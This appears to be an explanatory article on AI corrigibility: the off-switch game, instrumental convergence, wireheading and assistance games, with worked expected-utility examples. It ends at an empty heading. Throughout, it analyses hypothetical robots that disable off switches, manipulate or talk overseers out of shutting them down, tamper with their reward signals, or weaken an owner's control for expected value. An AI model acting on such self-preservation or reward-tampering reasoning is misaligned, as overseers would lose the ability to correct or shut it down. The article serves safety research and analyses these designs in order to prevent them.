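# AI goals that point to human goals: corrigibility, the off switch and instrumental convergence

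## Why would an AI with a fixed goal resist being switched off?

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's tendency to accept or assist correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Owners can stop and rewrite ordinary software as they please, but a sufficiently capable system might foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it. One proposal for keeping such systems corrigible is to give them an objective that refers to what people want, instead of a fixed one. The case for this proposal starts with the problem that nearly any fixed goal seems to give a capable system some reason to stay on.

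### Expected utility and the coffee robot

An agent, in this literature, is anything that picks its actions according to how well they serve some goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, applied the idea to any architecture, neural networks and theorem provers alike. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the goal ranks higher. Actions seldom have certain results, so the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the products:

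EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Omohundro argued that a machine would maximise expected utility because any other way of choosing wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off, and a system able to inspect itself would remove such flaws. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less sure that the pressure to do so is strong, since an agent loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. It is therefore safest to treat expected utility as an idealisation.

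Suppose a robot's utility function gives 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 for failing. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way; otherwise it is sure to succeed. Before setting out, it can disable its off switch, which lowers its utility by 0.01. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Disabling it has an expected utility of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so the robot disables the switch.

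That calculation includes no value for survival, and the robot doesn't need to fear death. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot gains by disabling the switch whenever doing so lowers its utility by less than the probability of shutdown, so it would still disable it if that probability were 2%. This result comes from everything the utility function leaves out. The robot loses the same utility whether a person presses the switch because a child is standing in its path or presses it by accident.

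### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their utility functions and acquire resources. His example was a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off because it can't play chess when it is off. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. Bostrom thought the word was misleading because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because not filing causes trouble that interferes with their other goals.

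Bostrom called the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. The thesis is that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Staying in operation is the obvious instrumental goal. Keeping the same final goal is less obvious, but Bostrom considered it in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself may lose nothing when someone deletes one copy, but if someone rewrites its goal, everything it does afterwards will serve a different one. An agent might still take on a new goal so that others can trust its promises, or drop a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it uses.

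Knowledge helps an agent make better choices, although an agent that does not value knowledge for its own sake gains nothing from facts that could never change its decisions. Resources, which Omohundro lists as space, time, free energy and matter, help with almost any goal. An agent with a modest goal can still want a lot of them. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using spare resources to check and recheck the count, as long as no alternative served its goal better.

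### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Goal preservation is the biggest obstacle to correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that maximises a utility function U, although its programmers meant it to maximise a different one, U\*. The agent may be able to work out what they meant, but its goal is still U, which does not refer to what they want. Switching to U\* would score badly under U, so the agent has reason to prevent the change, and possibly to hide that anything needs changing.

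Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the damage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems, so anything it builds must be corrigible too.

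Simple patches do not obviously remove the incentive to resist shutdown. Suppose the coffee robot loses 0.5 for touching its switch. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.49, so the robot leaves it alone. But the robot still does better if nobody presses the switch, so it has a reason to look for a way around the penalty, such as talking the person out of the room. Soares and colleagues compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They were also sceptical of making the agent uncertain about its utility function. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction without knowing what produces it. It would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and Soares and colleagues would still expect it to resist anyone trying to stop it from drugging people.

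Because the full problem is so loose, they cut out a small piece of it, the shutdown problem. The task is to write a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button such that the agent

1. has reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
2. has no reason to prevent the press;
3. has no reason to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about;
4. has reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
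5. otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

An obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down on command, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of c for obeying. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.9 + 0.1c, while disabling it is still worth 0.99, so the robot disables the button whenever c is below 0.90. Suppose it can also make certain that someone presses the button, say by behaving alarmingly, at a loss of 0.01. That is worth c − 0.01, which beats leaving the button alone once c passes about 1.01. The robot therefore leaves the button alone only when c is between 0.90 and about 1.01, and this range narrows as that loss gets smaller.

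Soares and colleagues used a general three-step model to prove that if the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will accept a loss elsewhere to make a button press less likely. If the reward is too high, the agent will accept a loss to make a press more likely, and might deliberately cause harm to provoke one. They examined a method called utility indifference, which tries to make the agent value shutting down and continuing to run equally, and concluded that no known solution met all five conditions. They used the button as a toy case simple enough to allow proofs, and did not expect these methods to be used to install literal buttons on real systems.

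### How strong is the case for resistance?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) questions the inference from "this would help" to "the agent will do it". He points out that money would help most people with most of their goals, but it does not follow that they would rob a bank if they could get away with it. They also care about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent acts on all its goals together, so showing that survival serves one of them is not enough to predict what it will do.

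*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies this doubt to the off switch. Whether shutdown is desirable depends on the circumstances. An agent about to cause a disaster perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown, so Thorstad drops the condition that an agent must never cause its own shutdown. For the gravest risks, the task that matters is the narrower "catastrophic shutdown problem" of designing competent agents that shut down on request, and do not block the request, when their actions would otherwise lead to human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Instrumental convergence alone does not show that this task is hard, because human extinction would itself defeat many final goals, including any that involve people's welfare or preferences.

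The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved, from six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices, that an agent will reliably act to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of shutdown in law and engineering, such theorems show that two traits that make an agent useful, patience and the ability to discriminate among options, can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

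Thorstad responds with the example of a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when asked. A request can change an agent's preferences if the agent cares about respecting requests. It can also change the agent's beliefs, because an urgent demand to stop is a sign that carrying on may end badly. Thornley's agent receives no such request before it acts.

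Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár proved a different theorem. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, and then construct new situations in which most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one merely because albino snakes never came up in training. Thorstad is also sceptical of the existing shutdown experiments, mainly because their tasks involve no serious harm.

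Some remedies reduce an agent's performance, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. For example, researchers have trained small agents to be neutral between short and long runs of a game, so that they gain nothing by extending their own operation. Such an agent keeps choosing at random between the two even when the longer run would let it achieve far more.

The original argument holds in full for the coffee robot, which has one goal, does not care about requests and learns nothing from them. Thorstad's replies require an agent that has picked up some concern for people, or at least treats their alarm as information. Which kind of agent training produces is still disputed, and calculations about the coffee robot cannot settle it.

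In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to state exactly which agents the argument applies to. Let X\* be what an agent expects to achieve if nobody ever overrides it, v the probability of an override, and L the expected loss if one happens. The agent then expects to achieve X\* − vL. For the coffee robot, that is 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.90, so the possibility of a human override lowers what it expects to achieve by 0.1. Clark argues that the same deduction applies to any goal that takes time and must stay in force until it is met, provided that overrides harm the goal on average and the agent holds the goal as "settled", meaning that it neither treats overrides as evidence about its goal nor expects them to catch its mistakes. A robot that knows it sometimes carries the coffee to the wrong room, and expects people to stop and correct it, is not settled in this sense, even if it has no doubt that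 it wants to deliver coffee.

This argument also avoids an objection based on *Instrumental Divergence*, in which Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly selected desires would do. Gallow found only biases, including one towards keeping their current desires. Clark concedes that the analysis found no bias towards survival, but replies that none is needed, because an early shutdown by definition lowers the chance of achieving a goal that takes time.

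Clark admits that the claim, with its conditions attached, is close to a tautology. Even an agent with a benevolent goal could gain by making an override less likely. It cannot serve human welfare by getting rid of humanity, but it could become indispensable or influence the people who control the off switch. Clark puts their number at roughly 20,000, in laboratories and regulators, out of 8.1 billion people. If the agent's goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, manipulating so few people would barely lower the total. The argument fails if welfare includes people's control over how they are governed, because manipulating the overseers would then harm everyone.

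Clark argues that the agent has an incentive to resist, but does not predict that it will. Complying may still be its best option, because attempts to escape control can fail and the agent depends on people for power, hardware and maintenance. Clark also calls the claim that training normally produces settled goals "a conjecture, not a result". On this point Clark is closer to Thorstad than it first appears, since both think resistance depends on whether the agent sees human intervention as anything other than an obstacle.

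That suggests changing the goal itself, rather than adding an off switch to a robot whose goal gives it no reason to accept one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a robot that aims to do what the human values, doesn't assume it knows what that is, and treats a human's attempt to switch it off as evidence. They studied the idea in a small model called the off-switch game. Suppose the coffee robot's goal is to do whatever the person wants, and the person has seen the child in its path. The goal then requires the robot to stop, and the robot learns this when the person reaches for the switch.

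## What does it mean for an AI's goal to point to a person's goals?

Suppose an AI assistant brings a cup of tea every afternoon to a person who likes tea. An observer couldn't tell which of three goals the assistant has. It might value tea for its own sake. It might aim for a high approval rating from the person, which tea tends to raise. Or it might aim for the person to get whatever they want, and currently guess that this is tea. These goals lead to different behaviour once the person stops liking tea, or once the assistant finds a way to edit its ratings.

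### Copying the person's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for working backwards from someone's behaviour to the goal that would explain it. An assistant that watches the person make tea day after day can infer that tea ranks highly for them. It could then adopt the result as its own utility function U and pick the actions that maximise

E[U]

which is the expected value of U, where U goes up with every cup of tea in the house.

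*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as an obvious flaw. What people do in the morning often shows that they want coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". Once a goal has been copied, it no longer depends on the person it came from. If a doctor tells the person to give up caffeine, or the person moves out, U still gives tea its old value, and the assistant has as much reason to make it as before. The assistant has the same problem as the coffee robot, except that it learned its fixed goal instead of getting it from a programmer.

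### Maximising the person's approval

Suppose instead that the person rates each afternoon from one to five stars, and the assistant maximises the total it expects to receive:

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r_t is the number the rating app outputs on day t, and T is the last day. This assistant does respond to the doctor's advice, because tea now earns one star. But ratings are an imperfect guide. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that approval feedback tends to neglect a decision's later effects. A strong cup at ten at night might earn five stars and then keep the person awake.

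A bigger problem is that the formula refers to the app's output, which can be high even if the person isn't satisfied. The assistant could log in and enter five stars itself. Seizing one's own reward signal like this is called wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares it to experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. The paper distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that goes into it. Entering false stars is close to tampering with the function. If the ratings came from a program that looked for tea through a camera, holding a photograph of a teacup in front of the lens would be tampering with the information.

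*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) goes through the obvious ways to make an AI pursue what its programmers like. The programmers could press a button to reward the AI whenever it does something they like, but a capable AI gets more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what they like. The programmers could instead put the button inside the AI, as a sealed box that evaluates events and issues rewards, and even have the box punish attempts to modify it. An AI that understands this arrangement still has reason to take over the box.

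Changing how the AI uses the box does work. The AI feeds each plan's expected result into the box as it is now and picks the plan that scores highest, instead of predicting what the box will put out after the plan is carried out. Suppose today's box gives 1 to an afternoon on which the person enjoys their tea and 0 to any other. The AI can make tea, or it can make no tea and rewire the box to put out 1,000 whatever happens. An AI that maximises the box's future output compares 1 with 1,000 and rewires the box, while an AI that judges both futures with the present box compares 1 with 0 and makes tea.

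Daniel Dewey described such agents in 2011 and called them observation-utility maximisers. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls the problem they solve the "easy problem" of wireheading, and it is easy, at least in hindsight. Reward maximisers keep finding ways round each new patch, but the problem disappears once the agent pursues outcomes that its current evaluator scores highly, instead of trying to maximise the evaluator's future output. Preventing the photograph trick also requires the evaluator to score the predicted state of the kitchen, because an evaluator that scores camera images would give the photograph a high score.

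*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved a general version of the result, using a model in which an agent can rewrite its own utility function at any moment. In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 permanently, after which it only has to prevent anyone from changing it back. The paper concludes that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function.

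An assistant that judges futures with its present evaluator has no reason to sabotage that evaluator, but like any other agent with a fixed goal, it also has no reason to let anyone improve the evaluator. To prevent sabotage and still allow improvement, the present evaluator has to score futures in a way that accounts for its own ignorance about tea.

### Dewey's value learner

Dewey's proposal was to make the right utility function one of the things the agent doesn't know. Let θ stand for what the person wants, and U_θ for the utility function the assistant would have if it knew that. The assistant gives each possible θ a probability in the light of its evidence, and maximises

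Σ_θ P(θ | evidence) × E[U_θ]

For each thing the person might want (each possible θ), the AI works out how well an action would serve that want, multiplies that by the probability that the person wants it, and adds up the results. The designers don't have to write down the correct utility function, but they do have to supply the range of possible θs, a starting probability for each, and a rule for what counts as evidence.

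*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), describes a programmer who writes down an AI's utility function, locks the paper in a safe deposit box and tells the AI to maximise whatever is written on it. The AI guesses that the answer is paperclips and starts making some. When the programmer says that the paper doesn't mention paperclips, the AI has reason to stop. Demski and Garrabrant call this a pointer, meaning an indirect reference to values that the agent can't access directly. They call a pointer stable if it doesn't give the agent an incentive to tamper with the place where those values are kept.

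Dewey's full version also looks ahead. The agent considers every possible future history h, a complete record of what it might do and observe, and weighs the utility functions by the probabilities they would have if that history came to pass:

Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_θ P(θ | h) × U_θ(h)

The post *value learners and wireheading*, on the forum LessWrong, explains this with a drone delivering a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether the customer is at work or at home. If each is equally likely, a drone that sets off at once will go to the right place half the time, while one that checks first will always go to the right place. If the drone weighs each future by what it would know in that future, it has a reason to check.

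A value learner can use star ratings too, but only as evidence about θ. As long as its rule for evidence doesn't count forged ratings as real, it learns nothing about what the person wants from five stars it entered itself, so it gains nothing by entering them. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied agents that have a motive to steer the values they learn, and constructed an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. An agent might also leave its ratings alone and instead make the person easier to please, which is part of what Demski calls the "hard problem" of wireheading.

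### The assistance game

So far the person has been a source of evidence, much like a barometer. But people who know that an assistant is watching may act differently because of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person a second player. Their model is called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and later researchers mostly call it an assistance game. It consists of

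- a set of world states S, such as where the cups are and whether the kettle is hot;
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the robot, A^R;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, each describing what the human might want;
- a payoff R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which is the same for both players;
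- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later payoffs count.

Play begins with a random draw of a starting state and a θ from the prior. The human sees θ. The robot knows the prior but doesn't see θ. At each step both players observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the payoff. Together they try to maximise the expected value of

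R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The robot's payoff depends on the true θ, which the robot doesn't know. The robot chooses its actions based on past states and actions, not past payoffs, so the basic game contains no reward signal for it to seize. Because the human and the robot receive the same payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, without anyone having to write teaching or learning into their goals.

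Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, set out the same idea as three principles in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Russell restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, they are roughly:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

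In the game these become the shared payoff, the hidden θ with its prior, and the robot's view of what the human does.

### What happens after a correction

Suppose the assistant initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the person wants tea and a 20% chance that they want coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The assistant can also find out for certain by asking, but this takes time, so asking is worth 0.7 whichever drink the person wants.

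1. Making tea is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Asking is worth 0.7 and making coffee 0.2, so the assistant reaches for the tea.
2. The person shakes their head. The assistant expects this from 10% of people who want tea and 60% of people who want coffee. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for tea and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for coffee, and after rescaling so that they add up to 1, the probabilities are 40% and 60%. Tea is now worth 0.4, coffee 0.6 and asking still 0.7. The assistant puts the tea down and asks.
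3. The person says "coffee". The assistant is now almost certain, and makes coffee.

The assistant has the same goal when it makes the coffee as when it reached for the tea, so its interest in keeping that goal gives it no reason to ignore the person. An assistant with the copied goal U could learn just as much from the person shaking their head, but U gives it no reason to act on what it has learned.

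Uncertainty has this effect only when the assistant can still learn more about the person's preferences. If the person leaves after step 1 and no further evidence can arrive, the assistant acts exactly like one with a fixed utility function that gives tea 0.8 and coffee 0.2. Russell makes the general point that averaging out uncertainty about the objective is legitimate when nothing can resolve it, and a mistake when more evidence may come. On this view, the new kind of machine is different because it keeps getting information about preferences from people while it runs.

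Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this for a robot that learns from a human first and then works alone. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot concludes that θ is below 1/3, with every value in that range equally likely. The robot will get no more evidence, so it should act as if θ were the average, 1/6, and make 90 staples.

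The same example shows why the human might not do what they like best. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more than paperclips, and a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if the robot were watching, it would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they give up 0.02, but the robot infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best pair of strategies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

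### What a pointer leaves open

Someone still has to decide whose wants θ stands for. The basic game has one human, but a kitchen may serve a whole family. Russell lists problems that arise when a machine's actions affect more than one person, including how to treat the preferences of evil people and wants that depend on having more than others, and how to compare the strength of different people's wants. Even with one person, the AI's goal could point to their instructions, their present preferences or what they would want after careful thought.

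A person's goals can also change over time. The 2016 definition keeps θ fixed, but real people stop liking tea, and sometimes ask in the morning not to be given any in the afternoon, even if they ask for it then. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human's preferences change from round to round and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The average payoff is at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, minus an amount that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that few computer scientists expect to hold.

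Two of their assumptions matter for the tea drinker. Their assistant sees the payoff after every round, as if it got an honest rating after every cup, and the whole sequence of preferences must be fixed before play starts. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as they would if a year of daily tea turned someone into a tea drinker.

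How evidence bears on θ is the least visible choice and perhaps the most important, because it determines whether a correction works. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes, A or B, out of blocks. Two blocks already stand in a stack. Shape A requires the next block to go beside the stack, while shape B allows it to go beside the stack or on top. The person wants A, so they put the block beside the stack. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone expects this move every time from someone who wants A, and half the time from someone who wants B. If it started out 25% sure that the person wants A, it is now 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40% sure, and goes on to build B. The person has no better move. The same thing happens whenever the robot starts out less than one-third sure of A.

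A robot that assumes the person is trying to be understood draws a different conclusion. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, because that move fits only that shape. A block beside the stack is therefore a clear sign that the person doesn't want the other shape. Some researchers worry that this reading depends too much on people actually trying to be understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it makes the robot more responsive to people's cues whether or not they are.

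Assuming that people are perfectly rational also makes it hard to infer their goals. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how well the robot expected the human to act. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from it. One that expected perfect behaviour couldn't distinguish between the many goals that predicted the same actions. The robot did best with an assumption in between.

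The assistant is also limited by the range of θs it considers. Evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero, so an assistant that considers only tea and coffee will never conclude that the person wants to be left alone. Most early experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) used around 10^400, to get closer to the variety of goals people have when using an assistant.

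Alexander doubts that behaviour identifies a single θ. A writer who spends the day drafting and deleting paragraphs while cursing at the keyboard doesn't have a preference for spending it that way. People also want different things at different times, and are sometimes wrong about what they want. Any rule for inferring wants from behaviour has to take a position on these problems. Alexander therefore argues that programmers who hoped to avoid writing down human preferences must instead write down the rule for finding them, and get it right the first time.

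Russell replied that this understates the progress. He argued that guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is hopeless, but writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct is not, and nobody would say that the algorithm merely moves the problem elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the approach, agreed that a correct rule would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves, but thought that any rule people can state today would be either too vague to mean anything or dangerous. Russell's comparison also depends on being able to prove the algorithm correct. Everyone agrees what a square root is, but it is much less clear what would count as proof that a rule correctly identifies what someone wants.

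## How would such a goal make self-preservation and other drives serve people?

A machine could be very good at working out what someone wants and still stop that person from switching it off. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might stay in charge of thinking machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when a machine would allow this, using the off-switch game, an assistance game reduced to a single decision.

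### The off-switch game

A household robot has found a box of old papers and is thinking of throwing it out. Its goal is to do what its owner wants, but it doesn't know whether the owner wants the papers. Let U stand for what throwing them out is worth to the owner. The robot has three moves:

1. It can act at once, disabling the off switch or otherwise bypassing the owner. This is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
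3. It can wait, meaning that it announces its plan and lets the owner decide. The owner then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or presses the switch, which is worth 0.

| Robot's move | Owner would let it go ahead | Owner would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | U | 0 |

As in any assistance game, both players get the same payoff, and only the owner knows U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the owner can't write down everything they want, so the robot starts with some doubt about U, however much the owner has told it. The game is meant to represent much larger situations, up to one between all of humanity and all AI systems. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out that it fits any decision an agent could hand over to a person, even if there is no literal switch.

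The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[value of waiting] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive, the robot does best by waiting. If Δ is negative, the robot acts or switches itself off, whichever is worth more.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the papers are junk, in which case throwing them out is worth +10, and a 30% chance that they are the only copies of something important, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the owner lets it throw the papers out if they are junk and switches it off if they are important, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Δ is therefore 7 − 1 = 6.

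A robot that couldn't ask would throw the papers out, because 1 is more than 0. This robot waits for an answer, and would still wait if the delay made the result worse for the owner by less than 6.

### Why the robot keeps the switch

The owner in this example is rational in the narrow sense that they let the robot go ahead when U is zero or more and stop it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every robot with an owner like this, whatever probabilities the robot starts with. The proof compares the moves case by case.

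1. If U is positive, the owner lets the robot go ahead. Waiting pays U, the same as acting and more than switching off.
2. If U is negative, the owner presses the switch. Waiting pays 0, the same as switching off and more than acting.
3. If U is exactly zero, all three moves pay the same.
4. Waiting therefore never pays less than another move. Averaging over the possible values of U can't reverse that, so Δ is never negative.
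5. If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, waiting sometimes beats acting and sometimes beats switching off, and never loses to either. Δ is then greater than zero.

The proof also gives the size of the incentive. Waiting beats switching off by the gains it lets through, which for the papers is 0.7 × 10 = 7. It beats acting by the losses it prevents, which is 0.3 × 20 = 6. Δ is the smaller of the two:

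Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

Some schemes reward an agent for shutting down, and designers could set that reward too low or too high. The off-switch game has no such reward, because being switched off has exactly the same value for the robot as for its owner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that can learn something before choosing, without giving anything up, should never expect to do worse by learning it. If the agent averages the value of its best choice over everything it might learn, the result is at least as high as the value of the best choice it could make now. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. For the robot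 with the papers, the owner's answer is information worth 6.

Neth also retells an example of Stuart Russell's, in which an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but if the delay left Alice worse off by 1, booking at once would be better.

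A robot that waits for the owner's answer gives up the option of overriding it, but an agent that only wanted information could hear the owner's "no" and throw the papers out anyway. With a rational owner this difference doesn't matter, because a robot that hears "no" knows that U is negative and would stop of its own accord. Neth shows that the difference matters once the owner's answer might be misleading.

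*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) changed the model so that the robot estimates what the human wants from the human's messages, and again proved that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. The human also needs enough information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, the robot can see things that the human can't, and the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown even though the human is perfectly rational.

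### A person's decision and a bolt of lightning

If a faulty switch replaces the owner and cuts the power 30% of the time, regardless of what is in the box, waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The robot gets 1 by acting, so it disables the switch. The owner also pressed the switch 30% of the time, but waiting for them was worth 7 because they pressed it in the right 30% of cases.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same contrast with lightning. If something shuts the robot down at random, the value of waiting is a weighted average of the value of acting and the value of being off, so waiting can't be better than both. A robot that treats its owner as another random hazard therefore never gains by waiting. It has a reason to wait only if it sees the owner reaching for the switch as a sign of what the owner wants.

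The robot also has to be in some doubt about U. Corollary 1 deals with a robot that is certain of U. If it is sure that throwing out the papers is worth 10, then waiting for a rational owner is also worth 10, and Δ is 0. The robot then has no reason either to disable the switch or to protect it. If the owner has a 1% chance of pressing the switch by mistake, the value of waiting drops to 9.9, so the robot acts. If the robot is instead sure that U is −20, it would rather switch itself off than run a 1% risk that the owner wrongly lets it go ahead. For a robot that is certain, waiting is therefore as good as its best alternative only if the owner never makes a mistake.

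Certainty here means being certain of the facts as well as of what the person wants. A robot might know exactly how much its owner values tax records and still not know that the box is full of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch can be useful even for a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly, because the person may know something about the situation that the robot doesn't. But an AI that keeps learning about both the facts and the person's preferences will tend to move towards the case in Corollary 1.

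### Self-preservation

The robot with the papers places no value on its own survival, but it still has reasons to look after itself. The third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell calls such a rule strictly unnecessary for a machine whose only purpose is to realise human preferences. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an article about Russell's principles, describes this kind of machine as purely altruistic but adds that it would still avoid damage. People generally don't want their robots broken, and a broken robot can't help them.

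The robot has reason to protect its off switch from accidents, but not from its owner. If there is a 10% chance that the owner's cat will step on the switch before the owner answers, the value of waiting falls from 7 to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. A cover that keeps the cat off but lets the owner through brings the value back up to 7, so the robot would fit one. It would refuse a cover that keeps everybody off, because it would then be acting without permission, which is worth only 1.

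The robot might also fit a cover that falls between these two, even though it weakens the owner's control. For example, suppose a cover always stops the cat but makes the owner's press fail one time in ten. The robot still removes the junk, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, but it destroys important papers 3% of the time, which subtracts 0.03 × 20 = 0.6. The total is 6.4, slightly more than 6.3, so the robot fits the cover. Its respect for the switch depends on expected value, so it will give up a little of the owner's control in exchange for enough protection from accidents.

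The same reasoning applies to repairs. If the switch breaks and the owner has no other way to answer, the robot has to choose between acting and switching itself off, and the best it can get is 1. Repairing the switch raises that to 7, so the robot would give up as much as 6 to repair it. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair its safety measures or at least report that they had failed, and in this case the robot would do so without being separately told to. The robot also has no reason to press the switch itself while the owner is still deciding, because being off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 7.

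Once the owner has pressed the switch, the robot can infer that U is −20, so it prefers to be off and would stop even if the press failed. Thorstad uses this kind of change in preference to challenge Elliott Thornley's theorem. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of what follows. Thorstad accepts that this assumption can hold for an assistance-game agent, but points out that such an agent may still prefer the button to be pressed once someone has asked it to stop.

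### Goals, resources and knowledge

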